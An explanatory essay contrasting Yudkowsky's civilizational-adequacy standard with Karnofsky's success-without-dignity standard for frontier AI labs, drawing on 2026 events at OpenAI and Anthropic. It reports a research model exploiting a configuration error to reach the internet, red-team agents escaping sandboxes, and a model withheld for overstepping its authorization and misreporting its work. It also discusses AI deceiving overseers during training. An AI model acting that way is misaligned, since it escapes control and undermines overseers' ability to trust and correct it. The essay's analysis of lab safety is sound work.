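# Civilizational adequacy and success without dignity as standards for AI labs

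## The two standards and where they came from

Civilizational adequacy and success without dignity are two standards for judging frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Under the first, a lab's rating depends on how far it falls short of what a competent, well-coordinated civilization would require of anyone doing such work. The second rests on the claim that badly run efforts can still avoid catastrophe, so a lab gets credit for whatever it does to improve the current odds. Most of the first standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, one of these labs, developed the second partly in response to Yudkowsky.

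### A model held back

A decision at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how far apart the two standards can be. In late September 2026, the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI found the model lacking in "staying within scope and authorization" (roughly, doing only what the user had allowed) and in reporting on its work. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Separately, that September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) recounts. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training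 on 1 October. The pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI's handling of this would rate poorly by the adequacy standard. A competent civilization would have insisted on testing the containment before training began, and would have wanted someone other than OpenAI to decide when work could resume. When OpenAI did test the containment, its agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the fixes.

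The other standard is whether OpenAI improved on what would have happened if it hadn't acted. Otherwise, it would have released a model with a known tendency to overstep and left the holes in the training environment open. It gave up weeks of offering a new product during what Bloomberg calls a heated battle with Anthropic. That counts as an improvement, though perhaps a small one. *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 commentary on the forum LessWrong, doubts that OpenAI's pauses in training will mean very much if the company can train the next generation of model in about a week.

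OpenAI also has a standard of its own, a promise to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping our development or deployment". Judged by that promise, it did well in September. It could also point to an earlier two-week halt in part of its training, which it describes as time taken to meet its own standards. But OpenAI decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. Civilizational adequacy and success without dignity matter because they let outsiders judge a lab by something other than its own word.

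### What the labs are doing, and why anyone may judge them for it

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. People disagree considerably about how much to ask of it. Yudkowsky asks for very little in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect failure. He would accept any strategy that gives "a significant chance of there being any survivors". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what human minds can do.) The failure he means is AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own gain control that humans cannot take back. Both standards mainly concern takeover. A fair amount of the labs' safety work has a different target, such as stopping novices from using a model to make biological weapons, and good conduct in that work is only partial evidence of how well a lab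 handles the risk of takeover.

Many companies make dangerous things and defend them as useful. Some frontier AI labs also argue that their presence at the frontier makes the technology safer. Their reasoning is roughly that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does, so it is better to have careful companies among the leaders. Those companies, they argue, can then find out which safeguards work, show rivals that the safeguards are affordable, and speak to governments with some authority.

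Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its safety policy, describes the policy's intended effect on rivals as a "race to the top", in which one company publishes a policy, others feel pressure to match it, and the practice eventually becomes an industry standard or a law. Anthropic says some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Karnofsky states a version of the opening premise when he writes that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

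If all that is right, a careful lab's commercial success is a kind of safety measure; otherwise, the lab is one more competitor speeding up AI development. The defence depends on the lab behaving carefully, so a company that relies on it can hardly object when people inspect its conduct.

### The texts and the people

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which published his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In it, he asks when a person should expect to do better than the experts and institutions around them. The question isn't specific to AI, and his examples range from science and business to bargains on eBay. His answer depends on whether the relevant part of society is adequate at the task, meaning that it has already taken every obvious opportunity to reach a given goal with a given amount of resources. An outsider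 with a clever improvement is probably mistaken if that part of society is adequate, but otherwise large and obvious improvements can go unmade for years because nobody who could make them has a reason to.

Also in 2017, Yudkowsky drafted a document that applies this sort of thinking to AI projects. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists six properties, from trustworthy command to serious secrecy, that a project would need in order to build very powerful AI safely. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that staff had wanted to release the text for years but never managed a revision they liked, so on 30 May 2022 they published the draft more or less as it stood, with reminders throughout that it dated from 2017. Anyone who assesses Anthropic against the list today is therefore using criteria drafted before the company existed.

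Bensinger also quoted a 2017 summary of MIRI's strategy, which shows what the list was for. MIRI had reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to think, and before that, somebody would have to end the immediate danger of some project building a lethal AI, probably with the help of a powerful technology. MIRI thought the most likely route to that technology was a limited but aligned AGI, and the most likely builder was an operationally adequate project with a lead over its rivals. It added that it knew of no project that met all the conditions. Adequacy was therefore part of a forecast from the start, as well as a standard of conduct, but people who quote the list as a code of conduct tend to omit the forecast.

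By then Yudkowsky no longer expected the forecast to come true. In April 2022, some weeks before the adequacy document appeared, he published a post usually called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and proposed that people aim instead to die with slightly more dignity. "Dignity" suggests serious and honest effort whatever the outcome, but he also defined it technically, in terms of the odds of survival. Bensinger reported in May that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares considered their own past alignment research a failure and had no new direction that excited them.

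Karnofsky replied in 2023 with "Success without dignity", while he was at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker he had helped found. He argued that humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover, which he put at more than one in ten, even if the labs and everybody else handle the risk poorly. He insisted that this was no reason to relax, because if the outcome is still open, every bit of improvement helps.

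That year he also worked with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop and pitch the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which a company says in advance which safeguards it thinks it needs before its models reach a given level of capability. Anthropic issued the first one in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account from an AI governance research institute, records that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. About a year later, Karnofsky began to spend much of his time advising the company on the policy, and he joined full-time in January 2025 with the RSP as his main job.

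On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four smaller revisions since then, the latest being version 3.4 on 8 July. Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it the same day in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He makes the connection to 2023 explicit when he writes that he does not think in terms of a "logistic success curve" on which the labs must either do dramatically better than anyone is on track to do or face near-certain disaster.

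He says that the views in the post are his own and not Anthropic's. But he is defending his employer's policy and his own work on it, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder. He held his position on success without dignity before he took the job, which counts somewhat in his favor. His descriptions of what went on inside the company come from an insider with a stake in it, so they are most useful where they go against his interest, as some do.

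### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the labs are often muddled because they address three questions at once: how good the labs' conduct is, how likely a good outcome is, and what would improve the conduct. Answering one tells us much less about the other two than people assume.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky are closer in their views of how well labs behave than their titles suggest. In 2023 Karnofsky expected even the best labs to have reckless and incompetent people doing frightening things. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he grants that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risk low on a voluntary basis, and he endorses the sentence "We can't leave this up to the companies." Anthropic concedes that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action, and cites a report in which the research organization RAND calls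 the highest grade of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) "currently not possible".

Who is to blame for the shortfall is open to dispute. Anthropic attributes it to a political climate hostile to regulation, tests too ambiguous to prove danger, and requirements that one company can hardly meet alone. This explanation is self-serving, but it is compatible with the idea of adequacy, which applies to a civilization before it applies to a firm. A lab that falls short through carelessness is more to blame than one that falls equally short because no lab in its position could meet the standard.

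Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree most sharply over outcomes. When a questioner in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* asked whether his gloom came from technical or social problems, Yudkowsky said technical, and added that "even if the social situation were vastly improved" everybody would still die. He thinks something like an adequate project is close to necessary for survival but nowhere near sufficient, so even a well-run lab could end the world. Karnofsky thinks such a project would help but isn't necessary, so humanity could survive even if the labs were badly run.

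A separate dispute, over what would improve the labs' conduct, is more about people and incentives than about AI. Karnofsky thinks a target changes a company's behaviour when it is ambitious and within reach. He reports that out-of-reach targets did harm. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not crossed it, though he does not believe the company made any unreasonable calls. He compares the new approach to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying for a personal record than by trying for the world record.

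People who want strict commitments answer that they want the promises fixed beforehand because they do not trust companies to do the right thing when it becomes expensive. Karnofsky calls this worry fair up to a point, and admits that flexibility to do the right thing is also "flexibility to do nothing".

Neither side of that argument depends on a particular forecast. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could still prefer reachable targets, if those are what get safeguards built, and someone as hopeful as Karnofsky could favour rigid rules because companies drift without them. In OpenAI's case, people could agree that its precautions were poor, or that they helped a little, and still disagree about whether blame or credit would make the company more likely to hold back the next model that oversteps.

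## What a competent civilization would require of a lab

Yudkowsky uses "adequate" to describe parts of society in a narrower sense than "good", and his 2017 book distinguishes adequacy from two ideas in economics that people easily confuse with it.

A market price is efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict the average direction of its next move. You might still expect a share to jump or fall on tomorrow's news. If you could tell that the likely gains outweighed the likely losses, plenty of professional investors could too, and their buying would push up the price until the share was no longer a bargain.

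A market is inexploitable if you can see that its prices are wrong and still can't profit from it. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 20,000 fools think house prices can only rise. Ten thousand shrewd fund managers expect a fall, but they can't bet against a house as they could against a share. They can only avoid buying while the fools outbid each other.

Adequacy means that people have already done the obviously useful things, and it is always relative to a price. Yudkowsky calls a part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people there have already taken every obvious chance to save more than 10,000 lives for less than $100,000. That part could still be inadequate at saving 100 lives for the same money, if people have left chances to do so untaken.

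Yudkowsky thinks people who notice an inadequacy are usually wrong to assume that they could easily do better. In one of his models, academics chase citations and grantmakers chase prestige, so a project that would save many lives but bring neither goes undone. If only the academics were at fault, a single researcher who cared more about lives could fix the problem. But because the grantmakers are also at fault, that researcher finds no funder, and a funder who cared more about lives would find nobody to fund. Everyone involved still works hard for citations or prestige. So fierce competition and brilliant staff at AI labs are little evidence that anyone has taken the obvious precautions.

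### Why a lab would fall short

Yudkowsky traces inadequacy to three causes. His main example is the intravenous feeding of newborns with digestive problems. For decades, he writes, American hospitals gave them a formula made with soybean oil. He cites a trial in which 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. In 2012 only one hospital in the country could supply a better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

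One cause is that the people who decide are often not the people who benefit. The scientists who could have run a large, conclusive trial would have won little fame by confirming what small trials already suggested. Lab executives differ slightly, because they would die in an AI takeover along with everyone else. But an executive collects a large share of the profit from releasing a model a month early and bears only one eight-billionth of the deaths, so a purely selfish executive would accept risks that the rest of humanity would refuse.

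Asymmetric information is another cause. An honest used-car seller can't easily prove that a car runs well, because a dishonest seller would make the same claim, so buyers discount what both say. Careful labs have the same problem. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of dated safety goals, omits details that might help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Anthropic shows the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. This is sensible security, but everyone else has to take Anthropic's word for what was left out, as METR and Redwood Research had to take OpenAI's word that it had patched its weaknesses.

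Yudkowsky puts most weight on bad equilibria, in which everyone makes their best move given what the others are doing, though all of them would be better off if they could change together. Sellers use Craigslist, a plain classified ads site, because the buyers are there, and the buyers come because of the sellers. A better site would start with neither. Similarly, a lab that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, even if every lab would prefer a slower race. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish policy options for governments to target the pace of AI development itself, or else explain why it hasn't. A company that saw this problem and couldn't solve it alone would do something like this, but so would a company that wanted to look as if it saw the problem, since publishing a proposal requires little sacrifice.

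Labs can fall short without anyone there being wicked or stupid. Yudkowsky warns against explaining failures by supposing that people don't care, and suggests checking whether any of them make extraordinary efforts. Some parents of sick babies drove for hours every month to get the better formula from another state, which few would have done if parents were indifferent. Lab leaders sometimes make sacrifices too, as when OpenAI halted training in September 2026. If incentives explain most of the shortfall, replacing the people in charge would do little to close it.

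### The six properties

Yudkowsky uses "adequate" differently in the list of properties he drafted for AI projects, also in 2017. In the book, adequacy depends on cost, so a society that passes up a very expensive precaution may still be adequate. On the list, a project is adequate if it is good enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving, whatever that costs.

Yudkowsky wrote the list for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like and what would count as minimal, adequate and good performance on each point. He supplied the levels but said he tends to divide things sharply into adequate and not adequate, so both "token" and "improving" performance count as not adequate.

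| Property | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Opponents of alignment work, and people who want an AGI in every household, do not hold power | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment, and not to the board | Every leader and board member understands the danger; the board accepts that technical leaders may prepare to erase the AI in case it tries to release the code |
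| Research closure | Staff tolerate colleagues who want to keep some ideas secret | A closed group keeps dangerous ideas to itself, with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | Random people can't wander through the building | "Your little brother cannot steal the IP"; the project encrypts its work | Major governments can't steal the code silently by routine means; all staff pass clearance-style screening; the code runs in a guarded room cut off from outside networks |
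| Common good commitment | Leaders say vague, pleasant things about democracy and sharing the proceeds | Leaders openly favour kindness to people and a good long-run future | Leaders commit to a long-run goal such as coherent extrapolated volition, and put not destroying humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders dimly see that an AI won't automatically do as they wish | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong; leaders expect some extra effort | A technical lead with a record of deep, original alignment work has almost unlimited say; everyone expects terrific difficulty; staff write down their assumptions and monitor whether they hold |
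| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Can compete with all but the very biggest, and get a year ahead on an unusual goal | Two years ahead of everyone, with no obvious way for rivals to catch up |

(Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should eventually pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. "IP" on this list includes a running AGI as well as its code.)

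Alignment mindset is the hardest of these to acquire, because people who lack it can't tell who has it. A leader without it can't distinguish someone whose worries are useful from an executive making empty statements about risk. Yudkowsky knew of no instructions that would work regardless of who followed them. He wrote in 2017 that getting this right essentially meant trusting him or Nate Soares, though he wouldn't rule out a project with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in charge of the technical work. This makes the list hard to use as a public standard, because an auditor can check for guards in a server room but has little to go on for alignment mindset except the opinion of Yudkowsky, who wrote the list.

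He placed both Google DeepMind and OpenAI in "the basement" on alignment mindset. He guessed that it might have been possible to save the Earth if DeepMind had closed its research, tightened its security, somehow gained the mindset and put trustworthy people in charge of the closed group. He thought OpenAI was further behind in several respects. With a lot of money, he would probably have founded a separate organization around the OpenAI researchers who could pass screening.

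### Why the weakest property governs

A lab's ratings on a list like this should not be averaged, as Yudkowsky's rule for combining projects shows. If a project with adequate closure joins one whose closure is only improving, the combined project's closure is rated improving, because the secrets now sit in a closed group inside an open organization. If a project that screens its staff thoroughly merges with one that only has them sign confidentiality agreements, some of the merged project's staff will be unscreened.

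That rule concerns two projects and one property, but he treats the six properties in much the same way when he writes that OpenAI's resources would count only if it were adequate on the other five. Suppose, for illustration, that survival requires all six properties and that each has an independent chance of being good enough. If five have a 90 per cent chance and one has a 1 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 0.6 per cent. Raising the five strong properties to 100 per cent would increase the overall chance to 1 per cent, while raising the weak one to 10 per cent would increase it to about 6 per cent.

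The arithmetic is too harsh if one property can partly make up for a lack of another. For example, a long lead over rivals gives a project time to improve its understanding of alignment. But time is of little use to people who don't know what they're missing, which is roughly why Yudkowsky calls alignment mindset "the real killer". Security, taken by itself, fits the rule well. In its roadmap, Anthropic describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link", and one of its main goals is to get many small things right.

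### Anthropic's security in 2026

Operational security is the easiest property to score from outside, and Anthropic is a convenient lab to score because it records when it meets, moves or drops a goal. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company calls these public goals rather than commitments, but they are still a decent guide to what Anthropic thinks it has achieved.

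Yudkowsky's adequate level includes running the code in an air-gapped room, meaning one cut off from outside networks. Anthropic does not do this yet. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of finished and altered goals, includes a February plan to simulate "at a very small scale" how its research might work under extreme security, with isolated networks among the things to try. On 5 May the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put people on more general security improvements first. It also said that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

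By 19 October Anthropic had built a prototype. In its latest update, the company says it has spent most of the effort running workloads in isolated test environments to measure how much the isolation reduces productivity. It has begun to put some of the necessary controls into its real systems and plans to run some models in isolation soon. This is real progress, but it is still some distance from an air gap around the most valuable code.

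Yudkowsky also wanted cleared guards in the server room. Anthropic says its prototype work did not focus on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". It has now added the physical security of data centres to a set of improvements due by July 2027, as it builds more of its own data centres.

Anthropic's public documents don't establish whether a major government could steal its models without anyone noticing. The company says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which leaves room for the best spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an outside report on how the United States might run a national project, calls frontier AI research in general vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly from the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the highest grade of security is not currently possible,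 but Yudkowsky's adequate level is lower than that. He would accept a project that a government could rob only with an unusual effort, and Anthropic may already meet that standard.

The most telling evidence on staff screening concerns contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that roughly 50,000 people had access to its models through platforms for collecting human feedback, without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the lowest grade of chemical or biological threat that Anthropic defines. This falls far short of clearance-style screening for everyone, although the contractors could only talk to the models, not copy them, and Yudkowsky may not have counted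 such people as project members.

Anthropic is therefore well past the little brother but short of adequate. This verdict is firm on the air gap and the guards because it rests on the company's own account. It is more tentative on theft by governments and on screening, because secrecy hides both good and bad news.

How much blame Anthropic deserves for its score depends on the meaning of "adequate." Anthropic postponed its work on isolation because it judged that broader improvements would increase safety more for the same effort. An adequate organization, in the book's sense, ought to start with the improvements that add the most safety for the effort. Anthropic does worse by the list's standard, because it is preparing to build powerful AI in the same period in which it doubts that it can have an air gap. Yudkowsky would say that a competent civilization would delay the AI.

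### Assumptions from 2017

A lab could meet the level of security that Yudkowsky called adequate in 2017 and still lack defences that any sensible person would now want. His levels hardly touch one of Anthropic's current projects, a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs really come from a particular set of weights, in case an attacker tampers with the model after training. Yudkowsky was thinking mostly about theft by people, such as foreign intelligence agencies, but models have since become good at breaking into systems themselves. Anthropic's monitoring plans cover "insiders (both human and AI)". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls offensive hacking the biggest driver of change in the risk report, although Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it.

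Other parts of the list depend on a particular story about how AGI would arrive. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the leading project spends at least a year with a system it can't yet safely use to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and kill everybody. Even leaked ideas might let a rival build a lethal version with a tenth of the labour. This is why he demanded such strict secrecy and a lead measured in years.

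After that, the leading project would use its AGI to stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled one, and would have to keep watch indefinitely. Its leaders could then veto every later use of the technology, including how humanity eventually used the stars. He therefore made the unusual demand that they hold good views about the very long run. He worried, for instance, that they might deny civil rights to minds running on computers, which could one day make up nearly the whole population.

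The plan also assumed that a limited AGI would be easier to align than an ambitious one. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments on Yudkowsky's list. She argued that a modest task, such as putting a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, may be harder to specify because "undesirable" covers so much, while an agent's own goals might have a simpler mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that humans don't have such goals in a form that anyone can extract.

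In 2026 several labs compete closely at the frontier and none is two years ahead, so every lab fails the resources requirement whatever it does. If no single project is going to stop all the others, the views of one company's leaders about the distant future matter less. Closure is also harder to assess. Keeping dangerous methods secret still makes sense, but outsiders now want labs to publish risk reports and admit independent evaluators, and they can't check a project that discloses nothing. The requirements on command and alignment mindset depend much less on the old scenario of one project with a long lead. Any group building something that might kill everyone needs leaders who understand that it might and who will listen to whoever finds a flaw.

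### No second try

Many industries are inadequate in some way without ending the world. Many patients died because hospitals were slow to adopt a five-item checklist, with steps like washing hands before touching a line into a patient's vein, but infection rates fell once hospitals adopted it. Anyone who holds AI labs to the adequacy standard needs to explain why a lab could not also make serious mistakes and correct them later.

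Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 he worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe to the sun's outer atmosphere. They could run radiation and heat tests on the sensors beforehand, but the sensors had to work the first time they entered that atmosphere. Engineers manage this by knowing exactly what a part should do in every situation they care about and understanding it well enough to predict how it will behave. They compare those predictions with a wide range of safe tests so that surprises show up early.

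Byrnes then points out that the method seems impossible to apply to AGI. Suppose someone wants an AI to do what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it would do things nobody has thought of. But AIs with the means to seize power would at some point get their first real opportunity to do so, and Byrnes thinks people would need the same sort of assurance they want from a space probe. He doesn't know how to get it. He adds that AI companies seem to lack the capability, culture and time for this kind of engineering, and generally even the desire to do it, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's list.

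MIRI's 2017 strategy similarly required both an adequate project and developers who understand how their system breaks problems down and solves them. The developers also had to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that the system is safe.

Byrnes argues that being reliable in familiar conditions is not the same as being robust in new ones. A car that works 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail badly at speed in cold rain. He was answering a reader of his post who said that labs now write a specification of how a model should behave and extend it as models improve, and that people used to this trend distrust abstract claims that AGI will be different. Gradual improvement does not solve the problem, so labs cannot count on finding mistakes in each generation of AI before the next. If someone feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere,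 testing one at a tenth of the yield, and then at two tenths, would not make the full-sized test safe.

The other half of the argument is that the failures may not be visible in advance. Yudkowsky wrote that a project must see the shadow of "invisible bullets" before they arrive. In the discussion under his list, he gave one reason to expect them. Developers have to train an AI on human judgments collected while it is weak enough to be safe, then rely on that training once it is powerful, when it may be able to fool the people judging it. A system that had learned to please its overseers would look the same in testing as one that shared their aims.

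Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people must develop their alignment methods on AIs too weak to kill everyone, then rely on those methods for the first time with AIs strong enough to do it, when no one would survive a failure to learn from it. They conclude that superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's, and they call for an international halt. This changes the standard, because in 2017 Yudkowsky could describe, at least in theory, a lab that ought to go ahead, whereas he and Soares now think that no lab should.

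The record so far supports half of this. Failures at labs do go unnoticed, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, across about 133 million exchanges. But the company found the gap, disclosed it and can still improve. Every lab failure so far has been survivable, which both pessimists and optimists would have predicted for systems that can't yet take over. So the claim that there will be no second try rests on argument. Anyone who thinks warnings from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones can reasonably reject that claim, and will then see a lab's shortfall as dangerous but not fatal.

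*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* argues that plans to use early AIs to help align later ones depend on an organization that can proceed slowly and stop when it should. According to the essay, a lab won't become such an organization unless doing so is among its top three priorities.

### Who says what is adequate?

One objection is that nobody has ever seen a civilization competent enough to serve as the yardstick, and one can always imagine a smarter one. People with forty more IQ points might have built AGI safely by the thirteenth century, and compared with them everyone is inadequate at everything. A critic could then fault a lab no matter what it did.

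The book's definition deals with much of this. To show that a lab is inadequate, a critic only has to make a convincing case that nobody took some specific, obvious measure that was available for a stated amount of money or effort. For example, Anthropic could have checked for eleven months whether its filters were running on all of its traffic, and no one needs a theory of the ideal civilization to see that the check was worth making. Yudkowsky insists on such specifics, and says it is a bad rule to find one thing to deride and conclude that the whole system is inadequate.

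The reply is weaker for the six properties, because the "adequate" column is Yudkowsky's own estimate of what survival requires. Nobody can look up whether humanity needs a lead of two years or six months. Anyone who uses the list is partly relying on his forecast, and should be as confident in the resulting scores as in that forecast.

Another objection comes from Yudkowsky, who described levels above adequate for some properties but mostly advised people not to pursue them. Excellent security would mean military-grade protection, but he found it hard to see how trying to get it would not backfire, because the organizations that can provide it are unlikely to have trustworthy command or a commitment to the common good. For resources, the excellent level is a single project that good researchers join and that others think it unwise to compete with. He warned that failed attempts to create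 one might leave the world with even worse competitors.

Beyond that he described an "unrealistic" level, a global Manhattan Project that no bad actor controls, that has far more computing power than anyone else, and that can take an extra ten years or more to get alignment right. He imagined that more competent civilizations were doing it this way. He advised against trying this, because the attempt would only create a more dangerous competitor, and the people likely to command it might do something terrible with an AI that obeyed them.

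The standard can therefore be sound for judging labs but risky to use as a list of demands. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who persuades another rich organization or government to start a careful project should expect, by default, that the project will have an inadequate alignment mindset. The visible properties are also the easiest for a newcomer to supply. A government alarmed by the state of lab security could take over a company, disconnect its servers from the internet and post security-cleared guards within months, and still have nobody in command who understood what the guards were protecting.

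## Dignity as conduct and as odds of survival

Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" on 1 April 2022, for people who, like him, no longer expected an adequate project to turn up. He judged what they could still achieve by comparing how humanity would die with and without their efforts.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Chris Olah, a researcher who tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought Olah's work would at best produce a speculative warning, which managers would find reasons to ignore. But without Olah, probably nobody would have tried to produce one. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about the labs. If DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later, but he would still consider that end more dignified because the two labs had held back.

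### How much of it was a joke

The post's date confused readers, as did its full title, which announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky cheerfully agrees that it is. Rob Bensinger clarified, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the title and that last answer were jokes and that Yudkowsky meant the rest. Bensinger found the title comical because neither a gloomy forecast nor a way of coping with one is a strategy. Yudkowsky was speaking loosely when he put the chance of survival at 0%.

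Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and that it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's pessimism or his way of thinking about it. In a survey the year before, five of them had put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. TIME (2023) nevertheless reported that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat" and that MIRI was changing its mission. TIME was right that he was serious about the odds but wrong about the change of mission, which came from the joke in the title.

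### Rules for people who expect to lose

Yudkowsky wants people to keep working to improve humanity's chances of survival, and most of his post is about how they should behave while they do. He rejects the usual meaning of "dying with dignity", which is accepting death calmly, because acceptance would do nothing for those chances.

Yudkowsky spends longest on schemes that assume the problem away. Someone hears good arguments that their clever plan can't work. They reply that if the arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well act as if the plan will succeed. He objects that people never do this just once. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they assume that away too. After three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Meanwhile they use up money and talent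 that could have gone to projects that don't depend on those assumptions.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader's summary, explains why Yudkowsky would rather change people's goal than their beliefs. If their goal is survival and survival looks hopeless, many people will do nothing. They could cheer themselves up by believing that some plan is likely to work, but they would draw other false conclusions from that false belief and make bad decisions. Or they could adopt a goal they can achieve by degrees, such as improving the odds of survival. The summary concedes that this is risky too, since pursuing a substitute goal may sometimes lead to the wrong action.

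Yudkowsky also forbids lying. An imaginary questioner asks whether people who know the danger should exaggerate how much hope there is, to keep the public calm or to raise money. He answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't even coordinate with each other. If a real chance appeared later, they would need help from the people they had misled. He also advises against public hysterics, because they would teach everyone to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves.

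Yudkowsky also rules out desperate crimes. His ethics, he writes, "aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He thinks no act that breaks a moral rule would really save the world, though there might be an argument about it if one would. If someone can't see the practical objections to robbing a bank to help the poor, he advises them to stop calculating consequences and rely on their sense of decent behaviour.

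A lab that followed these rules could not assume that alignment would be easy merely because it had no plan in case it was hard. It also could not tell the public that the risk was under control while its own staff believed otherwise.

### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky then measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, measured in bits when the base is 2, and each added bit doubles the odds. A project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", as he puts it, earns one bit of dignity.

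If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1−p). Doubling them gives 2p/(1−p), which is a chance of 2p/(1+p). The gain is the difference between the new chance and the old one:

2p/(1+p) − p = p(1−p)/(1+p)

| Chance before | Log odds before (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
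| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

One bit of log odds roughly doubles a tiny chance of success, and roughly halves the chance of failure when success is nearly certain. The gain is largest when the chance of success starts at about 41 per cent, where a bit adds slightly more than 17 percentage points. A graph of the chance of success against the log odds, called the logistic success curve, is therefore S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

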